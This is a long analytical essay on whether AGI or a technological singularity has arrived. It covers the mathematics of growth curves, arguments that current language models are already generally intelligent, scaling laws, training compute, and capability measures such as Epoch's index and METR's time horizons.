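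Vinge did not hold the strong claim consistently. He wrote that "our models must be discarded", but then predicted that superhuman minds would exchange thoughts at very high speed and would copy and merge parts of themselves. He also distinguished a superhuman mind that is like a human mind but much faster from one that is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Given enough time, people could presumably follow the conclusions of the faster mind, but perhaps never those of the better one. A limit to prediction is therefore most plausible for the detailed choices of a mind that is better in kind, and least plausible for physical constraints such as the speed of light, which apply to any mind.

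### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit. *The Six Epochs* gives a simple example, *y* = 1/*x*. When *x* is 0.1, *y* is 10, and when *x* is 0.001, *y* is 1,000. As *x* approaches zero, *y* passes every finite number. At zero, *y* has no value because division by zero is undefined.

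Von Neumann would also have known "essential singularity" as a mathematical term. In any region around an essential singularity, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than simply growing toward infinity. If he meant this, his remark was closer to Vinge's limit to prediction than to infinite growth. But nothing in Ulam's sentence suggests that he did, and "essential" may just have meant "fundamental".

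Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where Einstein's theory of gravity gives an infinite density. Most take the infinity as evidence that the theory no longer applies there and that they need a better one, not that any real density is infinite. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking's description of the singularity as a place where the laws of science and our ability to predict would break down. It is distinct from the event horizon, the boundary from inside which no light can escape.

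### Three kinds of growth

Suppose some measure of technology starts at 1 and takes 7 months to double. Its growth after that depends on how long each later doubling takes.

In **exponential growth**, every doubling takes the same time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every seven months is 2^(*t*/7) after *t* months, which is 1,024 after 70 months and about a million after 140. It becomes enormous but is finite on every date.

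An exponential curve also has no special point. Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the chart. If the vertical axis covers a range 1,000 times as large, the knee appears about ten doublings later. Steady exponential growth therefore can't give a date for a singularity unless someone chooses a level that counts as one. AI Impacts, a research group, asks why the billionfold level in 2045 should mark the disruption when Kurzweil's forecasts for the early 2030s were already so dramatic. Elon Musk's announcement in November 2026 that the singularity had arrived has the same problem if he meant only that technology is accelerating.

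In **hyperbolic growth** the doublings get shorter, and they do so quickly enough for the curve to reach infinity on a definite date. Suppose that the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time *S*, in months, for all the doublings is

S = 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + 5.103 + …

Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so S − 0.9S = 7. That makes S = 70, so infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. The size after *t* months is (1 − *t*/70)^(−6.58), which has a singularity at *t* = 70 just as 1/*x* has one at zero. On the standard hyperbola, 1/(*T* − *t*), each doubling takes half as long as the last, so a curve that began with a 7-month doubling would reach infinity after only 14 months.

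Shrinking doubling times are not enough to produce a singularity. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 7 months, the second takes 1/2 of that time, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4, and so on. This curve completes 100 doublings in about 36 months, far ahead of the curve that ends at month 70. But the sum of these times has no upper limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's forecasts for information technology are of this type, so his Singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. He expected the growth rate itself to grow exponentially, which is very fast but gives a finite value on every date, and he said that growth rates "remain finite".

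**Logistic growth** starts out almost exactly like exponential growth and then levels off below a ceiling, *K*. Bacteria in a dish grow roughly this way until they run short of food. With a starting size of 1, the formula is

size = K / [1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t/7)]

The amount added each month is greatest when the size reaches half the ceiling, and then falls. Yudkowsky mentions an old definition of the singularity as this point, when technology develops fastest before starting to slow. He rejected it because it includes no conclusion about what would follow.

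### What a predicted date of infinity means

Everything measurable in technology depends on finite things such as atoms, energy and time. If a data centre that uses one gigawatt of power kept doubling its consumption, after the 28th doubling it would need more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. On the shrinking schedule, this would happen after about 66 months, nearly four months before the curve reaches infinity. Practical limits, such as the time it takes to build a power station, would stop the growth much sooner. The schedule allows only about nine minutes for the hundredth doubling.

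The exponential curve passes the same limit, but only after 196 months. Although neither formula can hold forever, the hyperbolic one itself implies a date by which it must fail.

One such date, 13 November 2026, recently passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates. Their formula was roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until that date. It gives about 550 million people for 1700 and 2.7 billion for 1960, each only about a tenth below the usual estimates. It also gives an infinite population for 13 November 2026, when the world had a little over 8 billion people. Population growth had begun to slow by about 1970.

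A similar fit to data on AI would also have to fail, but the fit alone couldn't show how. Growth might slow, as population growth did, or it might remain very fast until it reached some physical limit. The second outcome could transform the world without anything becoming infinite.

### Why early data can't settle the matter

The table follows the three curves from the same start, with a ceiling of 1,000 for the logistic one.

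| Months | Exponential | Hyperbolic (each doubling 10% shorter) | Logistic (ceiling of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 21 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 35 | 32 | 96 | 31 |
| 49 | 128 | 2,750 | 114 |
| 63 | 512 | 3.8 million | 339 |
| 70 | 1,024 | No value | 506 |

After 14 months the largest and smallest values differ by less than 10%, a difference too small for many measurements of technology to detect. The hyperbolic curve is the first to separate from the others. To recognise it from its first two doublings, a researcher would have to notice that the second took three weeks less than the first. Kurzweil observed that a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, and that people therefore underestimate what comes next. By the same reasoning, a short stretch of a hyperbolic or logistic curve looks exponential.

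The ceiling is even harder to detect. Logistic growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, so at 3% of the ceiling the growth rate is only 3% lower than at the start. If the ceiling were a million instead of 1,000, the logistic curve would stay within 1% of the exponential for more than seven years.

A fall in the doubling time, for example from 7 months to 4, doesn't prove that growth is hyperbolic. Companies may have started to spend more or found a better method, and the doubling time may then stay at 4 months. The choice of measure also affects the shape of the curve, because a test score with a maximum of 100% has to flatten eventually, even if the ability behind it continues to grow.

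Researchers can also look for the causes of hyperbolic or logistic growth before the two curves separate. Hyperbolic growth requires each gain to speed up the next by enough that each doubling takes less time than the last, while logistic growth requires a limit that begins to slow it.

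## The view that AGI already exists

Some researchers thought AGI existed well before GPT-6 Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the best-known early case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), based on models such as the ChatGPT of that year. They admit that these models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong, but hold that such flaws have no bearing on whether the models count as AGI. Fixing every flaw, including the ones people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which they regard as a separate project.

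### Generality first, quality later

Much of the work of building a narrow AI system is collecting labelled examples of the tasks its designers have in mind. A large language model can also attempt tasks that nobody planned for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of asking a model for "equiantonyms", which the request defines as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A model that answers "give" and "take" has learned the task from the request. This ability, called in-context learning, extends a model's range from anything in its training text to anything a user can describe. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think it separates general from narrow intelligence. They also point to the breadth of topics, languages and media that the models handle.

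They compare the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. Engineers could program it with loops and conditional steps, so people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were better but no more general. If language models are like ENIAC, the progress since 2023 has improved systems that were already general.

The comparison clearly separates generality from quality, but it is weakened by the lack of a proof of generality for intelligence. Turing proved that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory, so nobody had to try a computer on every problem to know that it was general. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would even have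 applied his idea of universality to intelligence. Without a proof, researchers have to test whether a model is general, and it may have gaps that no instruction can fill.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limit their claim to information tasks that people can do, users can describe in ordinary language, and somebody can score. This leaves out physical work, and probably work whose quality takes years to judge, such as running a department. They concede that models which pass law and medical exams are not qualified to practise, because developers often tune training to the types of question on the exam. A person who passes can usually do many related things, but a pass is weaker evidence of this for a model.

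They divide their critics' objections into two kinds. A prescriptive objection is that AGI must be built in a particular way, for instance with explicit symbols and rules of logic. They reject such requirements because a good test should be enough, and a bad one should be improved. An empirical objection is that the present method won't work, and a system refutes it by passing a well-made test. Gary Marcus (2023) replied about a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, recalling that in the 1960s Marvin Minsky apparently thought computer vision could be solved in a summer. That example is a fair warning about overconfidence, but it doesn't show what these models lack.

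### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, a philosopher, a linguist and two researchers in machine learning and cognitive science made a fuller case that AGI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains their reasoning.

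Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, since few people have perfect knowledge even of their own subject, or the ability to do every task, since no individual can do everything. They also argue that it doesn't have to work as a human brain does or exceed human ability. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

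They then sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding tiers. The first, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, expert level, requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement for general intelligence because hardly any human reaches it.

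The last step is an inference from behaviour. We infer that other people understand from what they say and which problems they can solve, without looking inside their heads, and our confidence grows as the evidence accumulates. Daily Nous quotes the four as saying that people get credit for general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than language models have already supplied.

The comparison with individuals is the most doubtful part of the argument. People's gaps differ, so a lawyer may know no calculus and a mathematician may be unable to draft a contract, but both can remember a meeting from last week. Almost everyone has this kind of lasting memory, while GPT-5 scored zero on it in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. A model can therefore know more subjects than any individual and still lack an ability that nearly all people share.

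Another Daily Nous commenter, David Duffy, replies by comparing the models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe memory loss. He doesn't think these conditions mean that a person lacks general intelligence. This is a good reply if the question is whether a system is intelligent, but a weaker one if the question is whether it can do most jobs, because someone with severe amnesia would struggle in many of them.

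### What the Turing test measured

The best-known evidence for the first tier comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), in which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Leon Bergen of the *Nature* article) tested four AI systems. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

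| System | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and keeps messages short. If interrogators couldn't tell a system from a person, they would pick it as the human about 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 nearly three times as often as they picked the real person.

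But the same model's score fell to 36% without the persona, although its knowledge was unchanged. ELIZA, which follows simple rules, did about as well as GPT-4o. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games, and a witness's lack of knowledge was one of the best clues that it was human. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the success, since the model had to seem more human than a real person each time. Even so, they describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Passing it is good evidence of adequate conversation, which is all the first tier requires, so the case for general intelligence depends mostly on the expert tier.

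### From behaviour to intelligence

Several philosophers deny that behaviour, however good, is enough to infer that a system is intelligent. In the Daily Nous discussion, Tim Maudlin imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. A computer that looked up its replies there would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that the right output is never enough and that the way a system produces it also counts as evidence. Similarly, shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but not if they know that the shop may be full of skilful imitations. On this view, people who treat a computer differently from a person are using all the available information.

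No such table could exist. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants that the table is impossible in practice and says his point is conceptual. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system with good outputs can be much smaller, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. A model can't store an answer to every conversation, so it has to work out most answers from something far more compact. The table is therefore a poor comparison for a language model, though this doesn't prove that the model understands.

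Maudlin's rule about evidence is still sound, and it can favour either side. Someone who knows that a model was trained on most of the internet should discount its score on a well-known exam, but give more weight to its solution of a problem nobody had solved before.

Vannacci (2026) raises a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature*. He argues that people and language models are not two comparable black boxes. The concept of intelligence comes from human beings, and nobody has another explanation for how they behave. But engineers designed language models and know that they work by statistical prediction of tokens. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain the models' behaviour without appealing to intelligence. In his view, researchers would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain to establish AGI.

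This seems to ask for too much. Every working machine has a mechanism that explains what it does, and presumably the brain does too. People wouldn't stop being intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. "Token prediction" also describes the task and the form of the output much better than it describes the calculations in between. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers still can't explain in detail how the models' abilities emerged.

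### Five objections and the answers to them

Chen and colleagues also reply to a long list of more specific objections. One is that language models have no model of the physical world. Chen and colleagues answer that a world model is only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. By this standard, a system that knows a dropped glass would have survived landing on a mattress has some model of glasses and mattresses. Ali Hasan, a commenter on Daily Nous, points out that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. The reply will satisfy people who care about what a system can do, but it won't persuade anyone who shares Searle's view that correct answers can come without understanding.

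Others object that the models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner thinks this argument is much too quick, because general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them. An oracle could do part of this, since a system that gives a good answer to "What should we work on next?" can choose goals, and a simple program can keep asking. Pursuing the chosen goal for months without losing track is harder, and the oracle example doesn't address it.

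Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech with no loss of intelligence. Daniel Story replies that controlling one's movements is something humans do, so their own definition of general intelligence seems to include it. That depends on whether movement counts as a cognitive task, and most definitions of AGI leave it out. Conner's objection is stronger. He takes the argument for bodies to be that intelligence needs feedback from its surroundings, which Hawking had. Hawking also grew up with a healthy body, so his case shows that a person can keep general intelligence without much movement, but not that a mind can acquire it that way.

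Proponents respond similarly to the objection that models hallucinate, or present false statements as facts. They point out that people have false memories and cognitive biases too. Error alone can't disqualify a mind, but this reply doesn't address whether models know their own limits, an ability that Burnell and colleagues include under metacognition, one of their ten faculties. Another commenter notes that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of her answers are shaky. He thinks a language model's errors are completely unpredictable, which is probably an overstatement.

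The last objection is that children learn from a few examples while models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who needed ten years of learning plays just as well as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess, but if both masters take up Go, the fast learner will probably be good at it much sooner, and coping with new things is a large part of what "general" means. In-context learning helps the models here because it is fast, but what they learn this way doesn't normally last beyond the conversation. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and still learn and reason much better.

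Goertzel thinks something else is missing. He has used Astra and told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do on his own, but faster. Most people couldn't match an experienced AI researcher on the work he gives Astra, so that comparison is closer to praise than it sounds. The creative spark is harder to assess because it could mean different things. AGI should have the ordinary originality of a good teacher or cook, but almost nobody has the creativity to found a new field, which Chen and colleagues would place in the superhuman tier. Musser names learning as a further weakness of current models.

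### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Greg Brockman's claim that OpenAI had reached AGI was less definite than many headlines suggested. He said "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*), but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Earlier in the year he had put himself at "70 to 80% there", the trade magazine R&D World reported. When a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He added that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft.

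Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, a Swiss newspaper report, summarises his practical argument that a single system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, using the same software people use. Such a system is broad in its abilities and works more independently than the models of 2023 did. It still falls short of the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Constantin attributes a different definition to OpenAI, systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is even harder to check.

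OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard, and it doesn't appear to have made one since. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sam Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch. Brockman's "AGI era" is best read as the view of OpenAI's president, not as a finding by the company.

Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived but did not define it. His post, which The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces, mentions the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra and congratulates OpenAI. Brockman reshared the post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports Brockman's comment and Marcus's complaint that Huang was trying to settle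 a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus gave his own ten-point definition and said Astra met one or two of the points. Nvidia sells the chips, and TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* likens the post to a sales pitch for the next generation of them.

Huang had already declared AGI achieved earlier in 2026, by a much weaker criterion. R&D World reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman it would be enough for an AI agent to create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. One lucky success would be weak evidence of generality, since a system that could only make apps might manage it. In the same interview, Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. Building and running companies is economically valuable work, so that is an important limitation by the standard in OpenAI's charter.

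### Which definitions the case meets

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim is compatible with Google DeepMind's framework. *Levels of AGI* (2023), which introduced the framework, cites them as asserting that the language models of the time were AGIs. It rates such models as general but only "Emerging", the lowest of its five levels. Both sides accept that the models are broad but disagree over whether breadth at a low level of performance counts as AGI. The *Nature* argument goes further and claims expert performance in many fields. It holds up well under definitions based on how many cognitive tasks a system can perform, provided that they allow for a few serious gaps.

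The case that AGI already exists sets aside most of the other definitions. Chollet's is based on how efficiently a system learns, which is irrelevant by the reasoning of the chess example. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both count a missing ability as a failure of generality. The economic definitions concern work, and Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues regard speed, efficiency and profit as possible results of general intelligence, not parts of it. Chen and colleagues may well be right about intelligence, but a company deciding whether to replace its accountants needs to know about reliability and cost, which their argument deliberately leaves out.

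*Turing cycles*, a post on a philosophy blog, objects that the *Nature* article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term with much grander associations. The older meaning of AGI was also demanding. In Goertzel and Pennachin's book, AGI had to have autonomy and the ability to learn, both of which language models have only in part.

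## The view that greater scale and capability bring AGI closer

Many people who think AGI has not arrived believe that AI is approaching it, and they cite the steady improvement of the models as evidence. Greg Brockman, for example, estimated that he was "70 to 80% there", and R&D World reports that he expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought its abilities would still be uneven, but that even its weakest performance would be good enough for almost any intellectual task done on a computer.

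The reasoning behind such claims, the directional argument, runs as follows:

1. The performance of AI models rises predictably as developers use more compute and data.
2. The gains extend across many different tasks.
3. AGI consists of enough such abilities, each at a high enough level.
4. The gains therefore reduce the distance to AGI.

Researchers can test the first two premises with measurements. The first is well supported for text prediction, over the range of compute that developers have tried. The evidence for the second is strong in software and mathematics and weaker in work that depends on judgement. The third premise is a choice of definition. It fits well with Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities but not with Chollet's definition, which measures learning efficiency instead of skill. The conclusion also assumes that whatever current systems lack is the kind of thing that has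 been improving.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, data or size. A simple version is

error = floor + *a* × compute^(−α)

- The error is the average of −ln *p* over text that the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.
- The floor is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses. Text is partly unpredictable, and nobody can know in advance whether a writer will choose "big" or "large".
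- *a* is a constant that depends on the training method and the units.
- α sets how fast the error falls.

The reducible error is everything above the floor. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. A developer who multiplied its compute by five every year would need more than eight years to halve it.

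A small cut in average error can reflect a large gain in ability. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on difficult reasoning, such as the last step of a proof, and a better model assigns those tokens a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1. The average error falls by only 0.022. A model that has already learned grammar and common facts has mostly hard things left to learn, so later improvements may be worth more than earlier ones of the same size.

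The two best-known papers on scaling laws disagree about how to use extra compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a value of α close to 0.05 for compute, and advised developers to use most of any extra compute on larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), finding that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat a model four times its size that had used about the same compute. A scaling law therefore describes a particular way of training, and a better method can change its constants.

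Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value. However, these laws predict error, not which abilities will appear at a given level of error.

### How training compute has grown

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so outsiders estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which found that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second in the usual number format for training. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

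Each early GPT model used very roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining (the first stage of training), a million times as many as GPT-2. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst there, told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and serving its users. A hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times the capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic. He thinks a hundredfold increase every three years, or about fivefold annual growth, might be feasible.

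Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, cites reports in Bloomberg and The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all unhappy with recent large training runs. SemiAnalysis disagreed, saying that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had improved as expected but that Anthropic preferred to use it to help train a smaller, cheaper model. Both accounts are compatible with a scaling law, because an 11% cut in reducible error for ten times the compute can be exactly what the formula predicts and still not be worth the money.

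### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

By then, developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model. One was much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which trains a model to write out long working, correct its mistakes and try again. The other was to let the model write more before it answers. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it does far more calculation on a problem if it writes ten thousand tokens of working, and it can build on its earlier steps. Repeated attempts also help if something can check the results. A model that solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time.

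These methods support the first premise in a broader form, because more compute still improved performance. But part of the gain may have come from starting small. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning compute tenfold raises total compute by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. For this sort of reason, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forecast from early 2026, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute.

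### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that help distinguish these routes. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average error that appears in the scaling formula. OpenAI measured it on its own code, which it had held back from training. If the logarithms are natural, each value gives the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

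| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The decline was very uneven. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although the models were released almost three years apart, and that the figures began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore seems to have come from reinforcement learning and reasoning rather than the route the 2020 paper described. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement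 in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, because OpenAI held back only a small amount of data and changed its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) after GPT-4. If a passage has a total error of 100, a tokenizer that cuts it into 100 tokens gives an average error of 1 per token, while one that cuts it into 90 gives 1.11 for an equally good prediction. Without a correction, such a change could hide real progress. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's data and tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

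A more basic difficulty is that the floor is unknown. Between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, the error fell by 0.15, which is 16% of the reducible error if the floor is zero but 48% if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions will bring larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, but nobody can test this without knowing where the floor is. He also says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, so the prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from a handful of cases.

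### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do for its users, and no single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend. The models of 2019 score close to zero on today's tests, and today's models score close to 100% on the old ones. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method that psychologists developed for comparing people who sat different exams:

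expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))]

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark and *s* is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. If *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the available scores. It can compare two models that never took the same test if scores from other models link their tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

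| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

These values come from Epoch AI's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. They amount to a rise of about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 from GPT-5 to Astra. By late November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had newer models (Astra 6.2, Gemini Neon and Fable 5.2, all of which thezvi discusses), so 167 may no longer be the highest score.

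The index is good evidence that the best models have improved on a broad set of tests, but weaker evidence of how much they have improved. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius. The step from 150 to 167 is about twice as large as the step from 142 to 150 within Epoch AI's statistical model, but this doesn't mean that the systems improved twice as much in any wider sense. Abilities that no benchmark covers don't affect the score.

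### METR's time horizons

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in human working time, which is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on this measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's speed, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

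METR's researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks that range from seconds to many hours of work. They then ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*]

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half), and *k* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

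The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In an update, METR (2026) calculated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks explains part of the apparent speed. METR had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, which made the trend steeper by lowering its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

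The trend is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

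A tenfold increase in the horizon may also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes recent progress look more impressive, because the best models took about 21 months to go from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes to o1's 40 minutes, but less than a year to cover most of the harder range and reach nearly 5 hours.

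### Half the time, or four times out of five

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, read from the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons with 95% confidence intervals, using METR's data file as of early October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
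| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so which model ranks higher may depend on how much reliability the user wants. The wide intervals make this comparison uncertain.

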